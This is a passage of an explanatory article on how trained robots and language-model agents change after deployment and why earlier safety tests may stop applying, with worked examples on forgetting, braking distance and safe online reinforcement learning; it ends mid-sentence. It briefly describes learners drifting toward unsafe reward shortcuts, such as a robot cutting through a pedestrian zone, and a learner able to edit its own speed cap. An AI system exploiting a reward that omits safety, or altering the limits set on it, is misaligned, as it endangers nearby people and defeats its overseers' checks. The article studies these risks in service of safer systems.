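# Which safety properties survive when a trained system adapts on site

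## How a system changes after deployment and why test results can lapse

On-site adaptation is any change, lasting or temporary, to a trained AI system after deployment in response to its new environment. A robot may keep practising while it works. A language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, may retrain on its users' reactions, keep notes or gain new software tools. Developers do much of their testing before release, so the version in use a few weeks later may differ from the one that passed those tests.

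Developers might train a box-moving warehouse robot in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and check there that it never drives into a marked pedestrian zone. They then install it in a real building and let it keep learning. The real floor is more slippery than the simulated one and real cardboard sags, so over a month the robot changes how it brakes, turns and grips. It now delivers more boxes per hour, but nobody has checked again whether it stays out of the pedestrian zone.

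The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries things, receives a score and shifts its behaviour toward whatever scored well. The state is the robot's situation at a given moment (position, speed, what the camera shows, whether it holds a box). An action is something the robot does, such as turning its wheels or squeezing its gripper. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number the developers have defined, perhaps +1 for a delivered box and −5 for a dropped one. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In a modern robot the policy is usually a neural network, and the robot learns by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determine which action it picks.

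The aim is a high total reward over time, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that serves mobile-phone users and is running low on battery. Flying off to recharge reduces its reward now but may increase the total over the whole mission. The total includes only what the developers put into the reward. If a shortcut through the pedestrian zone saves time and carries no penalty, learning pushes the robot toward taking it.

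Several real fleets resemble this example. In *Deep RL at Scale* (2023), 23 robots sorted waste in three office buildings. They were first trained in simulation, then learned from 9,527 hours of real experience over 24 months. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues ran 16 two-armed robots on tasks including restocking groceries, and updated one shared policy from the robots' own attempts and occasional human interventions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies a similar scheme to 96 robots. When robots share a policy, one robot can change because of something that happened to another in a different building.

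Most deployed systems are still more static than this. Reinforcement-learning agents typically stop learning once they are in use, according to *Position* (2026), which argues that they should continue. Commercial pressure also favours continued learning. Markus Wulfmeier, chief scientist of the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, told Kahn (*Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, 2026) that simulation and human demonstration can bring a robot to about 80% on many tasks, which is close to useless in a working warehouse. Nomagic therefore trains its model on data from robots at customers' sites, and keeps older, conventional software around the model to catch errors.

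### Four kinds of change

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides a changing agent into its model, memory, tools and workflow. For judging safety, it helps to split changes to the model by how long they last and to group tools with workflow, since both sit outside the network in a form that engineers can usually read.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new data. It changes the weights permanently, in the sense that the new weights stay in use until the next update or until someone restores an earlier version. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model that learns from real users' sessions and gets a new checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights, every five hours. Whoever holds the weights can copy them, compare versions and run tests, but can learn little from reading the numbers directly. A customer can usually only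 try inputs and watch what comes back. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts a continually learning model behind an ordinary chat interface, which need not look any different after an update. The developer, in turn, typically has no access to the environment where the user runs the model (*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, 2026).

Test-time training also changes weights, but only for the input at hand. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) traces the idea to work by Sun and colleagues in 2020. A language model that reads a long document treats the text as practice material: it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), measures its error $\ell_t$ and adjusts the weights before reading on,

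$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and the gradient $\nabla \ell_t$ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. The weights thus come to hold information about the document. In the main design of Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, the model takes one such step per thousand or so tokens and alters only certain layers in the last quarter of the network. Beside each altered layer sits a frozen one, which protects what the model learned before release.

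A change to the weights is temporary only if the system is designed to reset them. The experiments in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) restore the original weights after every document, so a bad update cannot affect later documents. The reset also erases the altered weights. After an incident, an investigator can examine them only if the operator saved them, or kept the starting weights and the exact input and can repeat the computation.

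An agent can adapt even when its weights are fixed, because the text it receives changes. Context, the contents of the current conversation, is lost when the conversation ends, while stored memory lasts until someone deletes it. One system that Shao and colleagues tested saves records of successful and failed attempts and inserts the relevant ones into the prompt when a new task arrives. An operator with access to the store can read every entry, so memory is the easiest of these changes to inspect, but predicting an entry's effect is harder. Suppose an agent that plans routes in the warehouse notes that aisle 4 is empty on Sundays. The note is true and looks harmless, but it could lead the agent to plan a route through the aisle while staff are there doing a Sunday stocktake.

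Tools are programs that an agent can call, and a workflow is the sequence of steps, or the division of labour among several agents, for doing a job. Some agents write and store their own tools for reuse, or fetch code from public repositories. Other software searches automatically for workflows that score better. These changes last as long as the files stay in place, and they can spread to every agent that uses the same library. Engineers can read the code and the workflow if they have access to them. The exception is a tool on an outside company's server, which its owner can alter without changing the agent's own files. Agents that rework several of these parts for themselves are called self-evolving agents.

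### What a test result covers

A test result describes one version of a system in one range of conditions. For example, a test might show that the 3 March version of the warehouse robot stayed out of the marked zone in 5,000 simulated runs, with a given range of floor friction and at most four people nearby. That result remains true of the version tested, but it may no longer apply to the robot in the building if the robot has adapted or its conditions have changed.

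A released model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, outside approvals and red-team reviews (organised attempts to make it misbehave), all of which refer to one specific set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) therefore counts "loss of certification", rather than computing time, as the main drawback of learning in deployment. If a system produced a new checkpoint every five hours, a week-long review would end more than thirty versions behind. The system can also change while its weights stay the same, if its memory or tools change.

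A lapsed test result is weaker evidence about the new version of the system, though that version may be as safe as the old one, or safer. How much weaker depends on why the result lapsed, which can happen for three reasons.

The system may have changed since the original tests. The robot can meet a situation it was tested on and act differently, because an update altered its weights or a new note altered its instructions.

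The environment can also change while the robot stays the same. If somebody waxes the floor, a robot that braked in time in March may slide over the line in April. Wang and colleagues note that real-world deployment "is not a fixed test distribution", since new users, objects and layouts keep turning up. In such cases the robot can keep its old behaviour (retention), but that behaviour may no longer prevent the harm (sufficiency).

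The remaining cause, which is easier to miss, is that the system's new behaviour can take it into situations nobody tested. Suppose the robot finds a quicker route past the loading dock, where forklifts reverse. It may act exactly as before in every state the original tests covered, and the building may be unchanged, but the tests never covered the dock because the earlier policy never went there. Reinforcement learning is prone to this because, as Bista notes, an agent's actions influence the data it will see later.

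An investigator can partly tell the causes apart by swapping versions. If the new version fails the old simulated tests, the system has changed. If the original version also fails when put back in the building, the environment is at least part of the cause. If the new version passes the old tests and the original still works in the building, but the new version fails there, the investigator has reason to suspect the new territory.

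In practice, the causes often amplify one another. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a policy moves from a simulator to hardware. Many training methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate how much future reward an action will bring. The critic learned from simulated physics, so its estimates can be wrong on a real robot even in familiar situations. Training then favours actions whose reward the critic overestimates. Those actions lead the robot into states that were rare in simulation, where the critic is even less reliable, so the next update uses worse estimates.

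### How new learning overwrites old

A change to the system itself can damage behaviour that nobody meant to change. A network with two weights shows why. Let the robot's speed in metres per second be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 when the robot carries a box and $x_2$ is 1 when a yellow line lies ahead. In simulation, the robot learned to stop at the line when carrying a box. The weights $w_1 = 0.4$ and $w_2 = -0.4$ achieve this because they add up to 0.

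In the warehouse, the robot trains on another task, carrying boxes down open aisles, where the right speed is 1. No yellow line is in view there, so $x_2$ is 0, the second weight has no effect on the error, and training doesn't change it. The first weight rises from 0.4 to 0.7, then to 0.85, and approaches 1, and the robot gets better at the aisles with every step. Its speed at the yellow line, which nobody is measuring, also rises to 0.3, then 0.45, and eventually 0.6, so the robot now rolls over the line.

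This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys earlier behaviour that depended on the same weights. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in small networks that learned one set of addition facts and then another. It can happen even when the network has room for both tasks. In the example, the weights 1 and −1 would handle both perfectly, and mixing a few old examples of the yellow line into the new training would have led the robot to those weights.

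Large networks spread each behaviour over many weights, so it is harder to predict what further training will erase than in a network with two weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this kind of loss directly in language models. The experimenters train a model on twenty facts in sequence, with each update altering weights that earlier updates had already changed, and check whether the earlier facts remain usable. For comparison, they put each fact in the prompt of the original, unmodified model, where later training cannot overwrite it. For robots, As and colleagues warn that simply continuing to train a simulation-trained policy on real hardware can cause catastrophic forgetting. Safety behaviour looks especially exposed because it often concerns rare situations. For example, a robot that keeps away from the pedestrian zone collects almost no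 new data about it.

### From offline training to online learning

The warehouse robot's history follows a standard pattern, offline-to-online reinforcement learning, in which developers train a policy on existing data and then let it improve through its own trials. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) write the offline step as $\pi_0 = A_{\text{off}}(\mathcal{D})$, where an algorithm turns a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ into a starting policy $\pi_0$. The online step, $\pi_N = A_{\text{on}}(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D}, \pi_0)$, turns that policy into a final one after $N$ rounds in the environment $\mathcal{M}$. Even if the task and surroundings stay the same, the data shift abruptly from a fixed collection to whatever the robot's current behaviour produces. Designers can keep mixing the old data into training, or drop it and rely on what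 the starting policy already knows. Either way, they have to balance stability, which means keeping what offline training taught, against plasticity, the capacity to learn something new. Li and colleagues define both in terms of total reward. They measure stability by the worst drop during online learning below either the starting policy's performance or the dataset's average performance, whichever is higher. They measure plasticity by the gap between the best and worst performance during online learning. A robot could therefore count as perfectly stable even if it no longer stopped at the yellow line, provided the reward never included the line.

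## Writing down the safety claim and what it depends on

The reward may leave out the rule about the yellow line, so somebody has to write that rule down separately, in a form that a tester can check again after every update. "The robot is safe" is too vague to check. A usable claim might read: "The 3 March version of the driving policy enters the pedestrian zone on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips through the packing hall, with loads of up to 60 kg and at most four people nearby, provided that the floor is dry and the camera can see the line."

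The claim specifies a forbidden outcome, entering the zone, that a tester can count. It also lists the situations it covers (the hall, the load and the number of people), so a tester can tell when the robot is operating outside it, for example if the robot starts using the loading dock. The claim names the policy version because an updated policy needs its own evidence.

The tolerated rate determines how much testing the claim needs. If the robot enters the zone on a fraction $p$ of trips, the chance of seeing no entry in $n$ independent trips is $(1-p)^n$. For 5,000 trips, that chance is below 5% whenever $p$ is above about 0.0006, or 1 in 1,670. So 5,000 trips without an entry are good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but similar evidence for a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trips. If the trips are simulated, the result applies to the real building only to the extent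 that the simulation resembles it.

When people write down a safety claim, the assumptions are the easiest part to leave out. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that an instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone spells out the context and environment it assumes. They propose linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence stays valid. Engineers in older safety-critical industries record such links in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (1999) addresses how to keep that argument accurate as regulations, evidence and designs change. This is harder when the system changes continuously. *A Structured Approach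 to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles including the volume of live operational data, the computing needed to revise the argument automatically and the lack of common standards.

### Retention and sufficiency

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter on software engineering, supplies the vocabulary for separating retention from sufficiency. A requirement $R$ is something people want to be true in the world, such as "the robot never hits anyone". A specification $S$ describes what the machine itself should do, in terms of things it can sense and control. Domain properties $D$ are facts about the surroundings that hold whether or not anyone builds the machine. The design works if

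$$S \text{ and } D \text{ together imply } R.$$

Retention means that the adapted system still satisfies $S$ in the cases where engineers first established it. Sufficiency means that satisfying $S$ still secures $R$ at the new site, and this depends on $D$. Easterbrook's example is a door that opens to a valid password. The door keeps strangers out of an office where staff keep their passwords to themselves. In a care home, the same software still runs as specified but lets in the wrong people, because residents who can't remember their passwords share them.

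A deadlier case comes from aviation, in an aircraft where nothing had learned or adapted. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, overran the runway and went over an earth bank, killing two people (Ladkin, 1995, *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*). *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) uses the flight to teach the difference between a requirement and a specification. The requirement is that reverse thrust be available exactly when the aircraft is moving along the runway. The system instead relied on pulses from wheel sensors, which assumes that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway. On a flooded runway a tyre can slide over the water without turning, and the system then withholds reverse thrust when the aircraft badly needs it.

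### The same speed limit on a dry floor and a wet one

Suppose that the warehouse robot has a speed limit $v$ and needs a time $t$ to detect a person and apply its brakes. It covers a distance $vt$ before it starts to slow down. If the brakes use all the available grip, friction then pushes back with a force $\mu mg$, where $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $\mu$, the coefficient of friction, measures the grip between wheel and floor. The robot stops once friction has absorbed its energy of motion, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. The mass cancels, which leaves a total stopping distance of

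$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

For realistic numbers, Omron gives a top speed of 1.8 m/s for its LD-60 warehouse robot, which has rubber-treaded drive wheels. A physics textbook, UCF's *Chapter 5 Further Applications of Newton’s Laws*, puts the friction of sliding rubber at 0.7 on dry concrete and 0.5 on wet. Let the delay be 0.2 seconds, and let the robot's scanner trigger a stop when a person is 0.65 m ahead. (Both of these are invented for the example.)

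On the dry floor, the robot travels 0.36 m before braking and 0.24 m while braking, a total of 0.60 m, and stops 5 cm short of the person. On the wet floor, it travels 0.33 m while braking, which brings the total to 0.69 m, so it hits the person. The robot keeps to its speed limit on both floors, so a test that measured only speed would pass it both times. Omron does write down the missing domain property, that the floor "must be free of water".

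Even knowing that a floor is wet isn't enough to tell whether it is safe. Hypertextbook's *Coefficients of Friction for Concrete* gives published values from 0.6 to 0.85 for dry concrete and from 0.45 to 0.75 for wet concrete. The dry values give stopping distances of 0.55 to 0.64 m, all within the distance limit. The wet values give 0.58 to 0.73 m, so some wet floors would be safe and others wouldn't, and somebody has to measure the friction of the actual floor. Cutting the speed limit to 1.6 m/s would keep the stopping distance within the limit over the whole range, since it would be 0.61 m at the lowest friction.

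The formula can also underestimate stopping distance, because real brakes may not use all the grip. *Test braking distance*, a guide from the robot maker MiR, therefore tells installers to measure stopping under site conditions. It calls for tests with the heaviest and lightest loads, in every speed range and on the steepest slope, with five repeats at each speed. It recommends, as a starting point, that the robot stop at least 215 mm from the test object. The robot in the example would fail that standard on the dry floor too.

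Now suppose the floor stays dry, but the speed limit is only a learned behavior of the policy. An update that rewards faster deliveries raises the speed to 2.0 m/s and the stopping distance to 0.69 m, the same distance as on the wet floor. The old limit would still have been enough, but the robot no longer keeps to it, so retention has failed and sufficiency hasn't. Restoring the earlier version solves this problem. It wouldn't help on the wet floor, because the earlier version also drives at 1.8 m/s.

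Learning can cause both failures at once, because practice also wears down the robot's hardware. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, notes that grippers wear, calibration drifts, and software rollback doesn't repair a damaged object. If a month of hard braking smoothed the rubber tread, rollback would restore the old policy to a robot with less grip than the one that passed the tests.

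### What holds a property up

Whether a property survives adaptation should depend on what keeps it true. The claim that the warehouse robot stays below 1.8 m/s might rest on a separate device that limits its speed, on a mathematical proof, or only on the robot's past behavior.

| What holds the property up | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism the learner cannot change | The motor controller ignores any command above 1.8 m/s | The controller, its settings and its speed sensor |
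| A proof over a range of weights | Every policy within a stated distance of the tested one stays below 1.8 m/s | The weights staying in that range, and the inputs the proof allows for |
| A proof about one set of weights | The 3 March policy never requests more than 1.8 m/s | Those exact weights and the same range of inputs |
| An observed tendency of the learned policy | The robot stayed below 1.8 m/s in 5,000 runs | Nobody knows exactly: perhaps any weight, or the mix of situations it meets |

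Mechanisms outside the learner include speed caps, emergency stops and shields that block or replace unsafe actions. European law relies on keeping such mechanisms separate from the learner. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of a machine's safety functions as part of its risk assessment. It then bars the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including during the machine's learning phase. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within its defined task and movement space. If the speed cap is a number in a file that a software agent can edit, adaptation can change it, so it doesn't count as outside the learner.

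A proof about one set of weights is more fragile. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, define it as follows. The network is a function $f$, $D_{\text{in}}$ is the set of inputs to cover and $D_{\text{out}}$ is the set of safe outputs. The property is

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } D_{\text{in}}, \quad f(x) \text{ is in } D_{\text{out}}.$$

The proof no longer applies if fine-tuning changes the function $f$ or if the network receives inputs outside $D_{\text{in}}$, but part of it may be reusable. Many proofs bound the values in each layer in turn. If the values in an early layer still fall within the old bounds after the change, and the later layers are unchanged, the rest of the proof still holds.

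In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the old proof depends on a certain neuron staying between 0 and 12. The two inputs originally ranged from −1 to 1, and the engineers now want to allow values up to 1.1. A quick estimate puts the neuron's new maximum at 12.4, which is over the limit, but it adds the largest values of two earlier neurons that can't both be large at once. An exact calculation over just the first two layers gives a maximum of 6.2, so the proof still holds for the wider range. Cheng and Yan also cover fine-tuned networks, by checking each changed layer against the old limits. They tried the approach on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a lane by camera, and in the best case re-proving the property took 0.16% of the original time. If a check fails, the network may still be safe, but the engineers have to prove it another way.

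The table suggests how to predict whether a property will survive an update. If supports $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_k$ together guarantee a property, it still holds after any update that leaves all of them true. The motor controller's cap should therefore survive any change to the policy's weights, and a certificate for a range of weights should hold until the weights leave that range. A proof about one set of weights should stop applying at the first update, although the behaviour may well continue. Nobody has a list of supports for an observed tendency, so nobody can tell in advance which updates are harmless.

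So far this is only reasoning, and it is close to a truism unless somebody lists the supports before the update. Otherwise one could explain away the loss of any property by adding a support that everyone had forgotten. Losing the original supports also doesn't prove that the property is lost, because it can persist by luck or because the new version preserves it for some other reason. Experiments are needed to show how often learned tendencies persist this way, and how often the learner can affect mechanisms that were supposed to be separate from it.

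A written list also shows which claims to check again. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an update to one component may need only local checks if the component still provides what the parts around it rely on, but a change to how the parts exchange information may undermine several claims. A change in the environment might invalidate the measurements behind one of the robot's warning thresholds even if the robot remains safe. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes monitors that detect when a design-time assumption no longer holds, and a method called ReASSURE that finds the parts of a safety argument an update affects. Such tools depend on the list being complete, and Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, warn that the impact of a change may not be obvious.

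### Whether to allow adaptation at all

The simplest way to preserve what a safety claim depends on is to forbid learning after release. Engineers can test a frozen policy for as long as they like, catalogue its failures and establish the limits of its performance, and the results apply to the version in use. *Position*, which argues for continual learning, presents this case for freezing the policy and then responds to it.

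*Position* replies that the world changes around a fixed policy, and it names four sources of change: the system's own actions alter its surroundings, conditions drift for outside reasons such as wear or the seasons, people revise their goals and safety rules, and situations come up that nobody foresaw. The policy then either gets worse or needs people to retrain it, and both carry risks. The paper makes an exception for problems that a fixed policy can fully master, such as checkers, which a program has provably solved.

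An experiment called Rusting Pendulum illustrates the decay. A simulated agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there while rust steadily stiffens the hinge. One agent learns throughout a run of 250,000 steps, and every 30,000 steps the experimenters save a copy of its policy and run the copy without further learning. The later copies do as well as the learner when the hinge stays clean, but they fall behind when it rusts because they never learned the stronger pushes that a stiff hinge needs. The learner stays close to the best possible score even as the hinge rusts. The pattern held over 30 runs.

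This is good evidence that frozen policies can decay but weak evidence that learning is safer. The reward in the experiment measures exactly what the experimenters care about, and dropping the rod loses only a few points. On the wet warehouse floor, a robot would have to overshoot before it could learn to slow down, and it would learn this only if the reward penalised overshooting. *Position* limits its argument to systems that receive a feedback signal people can trust. Its examples are click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions, which all measure usefulness. A robot could do well on such a signal while having more near misses with pedestrians.

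*Position* also concedes part of the opposing case when it recommends constant monitoring and fallback policies for when the learner misbehaves. A fallback is reassuring only if somebody has tested it and kept it fixed. The paper also recommends treating checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". That is hard to reconcile with a safety claim that names a version, or with the Machinery Regulation, which requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded to a machine, kept for five years after each upload.

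Defenders of frozen policies have to explain how long a test result stays valid and who will notice when it no longer is. The car industry tests heavily before release but doesn't assume that one round of testing is enough. According to Cheng and Yan, its recent safety guidelines recommend monitoring for abnormal cases in operation, and engineers should then use those cases to improve the network. Periodic retraining of this kind raises the same question of retention as continual learning, but it leaves time for tests between versions.

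Operators can also freeze some parts of a system and let others learn. In the warehouse, they might fix the speed limit and the braking software and let the robot keep improving its grip on boxes. A better grip could still affect stopping, because the robot may start to carry heavier boxes. Mass cancels out of the simple formula for braking distance, but MiR lists payload among the factors that lengthen a real robot's braking distance, so the operators would need to limit the load as well.

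## Limiting harm during a robot's first online updates

If operators let a robot keep learning, its first few hours on site need the most care. A policy that worked well after offline training often gets worse once online learning begins and can take thousands of steps to recover.

### Why performance dips

The problem usually starts with the critic, the network that estimates future reward. During offline training, the critic learns from a fixed record of what people or earlier policies did. Suppose the warehouse robot's record contains thousands of corners, all taken at 0.5 to 1 m/s. Faster corners saved time, so the critic may extend the pattern and assign 9 points to a corner taken at 1.6 m/s. The true value is 2 because the box slides off, but the record has no corners that fast to correct the estimate.

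Some of the critic's estimates will be too low and others too high, and training favours the high ones. The errors also spread, because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. It values an action at the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times its estimate for what comes next. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the approach to the corner earns no immediate reward. If the critic values what comes next at 9 when the true value is 2, it values the approach at 8.1 instead of 1.8.

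Offline algorithms counter this with deliberately pessimistic estimates. Conservative Q-learning, a common example, lowers the estimates for actions the policy favours relative to those for actions in the record. Engineers often relax this pessimism when online learning starts, because it also holds back improvement. The robot then tries the fast corner and drops the box. The overestimate did no damage offline, and the robot discovers it only by making this mistake. The drop corrects that estimate, but the update also shifts others that depend on the same weights. The robot's next estimates may be worse, because it now has to deal with a box lying in the aisle, which the record never showed. As and colleagues described the same spiral in policies that move from a simulator to hardware.

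*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the dip in simulated running and hopping robots. Across 24 runs (eight settings, three runs each), the median time for the score to return to its starting level was 12,000 online steps. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps and all 24 within 38,000. For a robot that chooses five actions a second, 12,000 steps would take 40 minutes and 38,000 a little over two hours. The average drop was about 60% larger when the experimenters also changed gravity, friction, noise and the reward, which is closer to what happens at a new site. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates.

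A cautious starting policy doesn't always lead to better performance. The experimenters also compared cautious policies, trained to avoid uncertain predictions, with optimistic ones, trained to seek high predicted reward. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert, the cautious policies averaged 86 after fine-tuning on an unchanged task, and the optimistic ones averaged 57. When the task and the physics changed, the cautious policies averaged 34 and the optimistic ones 68. Developers may therefore be most tempted to choose an optimistic policy for sites that differ from the training conditions, where its mistakes are also hardest to foresee.

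### Keeping the new policy near the old one

*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) studies how to prevent the dip when the old data are no longer available, as might happen if the robot's maker doesn't share them. It uses six simulated tasks involving a four-legged robot in a maze, an arm in a kitchen and a many-jointed hand. It measures the dip as the fall from the initial success rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 online steps.

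In experiments that stopped mixing old data into the online training, success often fell sharply at the start. The usual remedies of updating the critic more often and letting the old policy collect new data for a while before the first update didn't reliably prevent this. Penalising changes to the critic slowed its drift, but success still collapsed.

ANCHOR therefore restrains the policy. At online step $t$, training maximises

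$$\mathbb{E}[Q_t(s,a)] - \beta_t\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{off}}), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 \max\!\left(1 - \frac{t}{T},\, 0\right).$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate for action $a$ in state $s$. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the offline policy, and is zero if they are the same. The weight $\beta_t$ falls linearly to zero over $T$ steps, where $T$ ranges from 40,000 to 160,000 in the main experiments.

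In an idealised case, the best policy under this rule chooses each action with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{off}}(a)\,e^{Q_t(a)/\beta_t}$. Suppose the offline policy takes the corner fast 1% of the time, and the critic wrongly values taking it fast at 9 and correctly values taking it slowly at 7. With $\beta_t = 1$, the robot takes the corner fast 7% of the time. This rises to 60% when $\beta_t = 0.4$ and to more than 99% when $\beta_t = 0.2$. The penalty gives the robot time to correct the critic, during which it drops a few boxes. If the critic still overvalues the fast corner by this much when the penalty fades, the robot will take the corner fast almost every time.

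With ANCHOR, the success rate fell by an average of 11.7 percentage points in the first 100,000 steps, compared with 36.7 points for a method that only collects new data before updating and 38.5 for ordinary conservative Q-learning. ANCHOR also had the highest average success rate after 400,000 steps, at 96%. In three tasks, Cho and colleagues compared ANCHOR with a constant penalty and with no penalty. Without a penalty, the early collapse was large in all three tasks. A constant penalty suppressed the collapse but could limit later improvement.

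Results on some tasks were less reassuring than the averages. In one kitchen task, the drop was only 3 points over the first 100,000 steps but 22 points over all 400,000. The penalty ran out after 160,000 steps, so ANCHOR may have postponed some of the drop. In the door-opening task, every method's success rate reached zero at some point during the online run.

Separate kitchen runs tested how quickly a policy reaches states that the old data barely covers. A state counted as unfamiliar if its novelty score was higher than those of 95% of a sample of offline states. Even with ANCHOR, which holds the policy close to the old one, 44% of the states in the first 30,000 steps were unfamiliar. A comparison method that imitated the old data, with a weight that decreased over time, had 77% unfamiliar states and a drop of 58 points, against 3 for ANCHOR. The link between unfamiliar states and the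 size of the drop is only an association, since the methods also differed in their access to data.

### The old policy or the old data

When operators still have the old data, Li and colleagues recommend in their three-regimes account staying close to either the data or the old policy, whichever earned more reward. If the policy earns more than the average in its dataset, engineers should protect it by delaying the first updates or keeping the pessimism from offline training. If the data are better, as when a policy has learned poorly from expert demonstrations, engineers should keep replaying the data, typically as half of each training batch. If the two are about equal, either approach should work.

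The account was right in 45 of 63 combinations of dataset, task and training method, and the opposite approach won in only 3. It was right in 24 of the 32 cases where the policy was better than the data, 19 of the 23 where the data were better, and 2 of the 8 close cases, though the differences in the close cases were mostly small. The critic's behaviour suggests why the choice matters. In a representative case where the data were better, training without them drove the critic's error on the old data above 1,000, and its value estimates diverged. Where the policy was better, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates did not diverge.

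This advice is based on reward, so someone worried about harm might choose differently. In 27 of the 32 cases where the policy was better than the data, delaying the first updates beat keeping the pessimism, even though pessimism did more to limit early losses. In 13 of the 23 cases where the data were better, resetting the network to random weights and relearning with the old data beat replay alone. Such a reset would be hard to justify for a robot working near people, because the robot would start its first day without any of its learned skills.

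Comparing the policy and the data on safety could also give a different result from comparing them on reward. Careful human drivers might deliver fewer boxes than the robot's policy but enter the pedestrian zone less often. Engineers should then stay close to the policy if they are measuring reward, but close to the drivers' data if they are measuring zone entries. Li and colleagues don't test this, and they assume that the environment is the same before and after deployment.

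### What the dip shows about safety

These studies show that behaviour can change a great deal within the first updates, so test results for the offline policy may no longer apply within hours. They don't show how much harm the change would do, because they all measure reward or task success. A robot that stops in an aisle may hurt nobody even though it gets no reward, and a robot may get more reward than ever by cutting through the pedestrian zone, where it could injure someone.

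The second case has a counterpart on real hardware. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Josifovski, Gu and colleagues let a robot arm adapt for reward alone. Its reward improved slightly, but the arm sped up, overshot its targets and ran into its joint safety limits, so anyone checking only the reward would have approved the update.

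A policy still needs separate safety measures after good offline training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that in offline-to-online training, a policy must meet online safety requirements from the moment it starts collecting new data.

### A limit on average cost

Engineers can put safety into the training itself by counting harm separately from reward. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost $c_t$, which might be 1 when the robot enters the pedestrian zone and 0 otherwise, and a limit $b$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

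$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the trips the robot might make, so the limit allows violations as long as they are rare enough on average. Ignoring the discount $\gamma$, suppose $b$ is 0.001, or one entry per 1,000 trips, and the robot makes 10,000 trips a month. Policy A enters the zone on 10 of them, scattered at random. Policy B enters the zone on all 10 trips that start at the loading dock and on none of the others. Both average 0.001 and meet the limit, but B gives no protection to people who walk past the dock.

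Discounting can loosen the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an entry 200 steps into a trip counts as only $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13, of an entry. The robot could then enter the zone at that point on 1 trip in 134 and still meet a limit of 0.001. Engineers who want to limit the number of entries should either not discount them or set a limit that accounts for the discount.

A stricter rule applies to every state separately. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes both kinds of rule. In the stricter one, a function $h(s)$ is positive whenever state $s$ violates the constraint, and the robot must keep $h(s) \le 0$ throughout, so good trips can't make up for a bad one. To obey this rule while learning, the robot needs to know before it acts whether an action will lead to a violation.

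### Handing control to a recovery policy

Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping harmful trials rare or impossible. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses learned predictions of failure to do this. It defines a failure as an event that needs a person to step in, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach.

Before online learning, three components are trained on three sets of demonstrations. The task policy learns from successful attempts, and the recovery policy learns from examples of backing away from trouble. The world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions, learns from both successes and failures.

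Online, the task policy proposes an action and the world model simulates the next $H$ steps. The system adds up the predicted chances of failure, with later ones counting for less:

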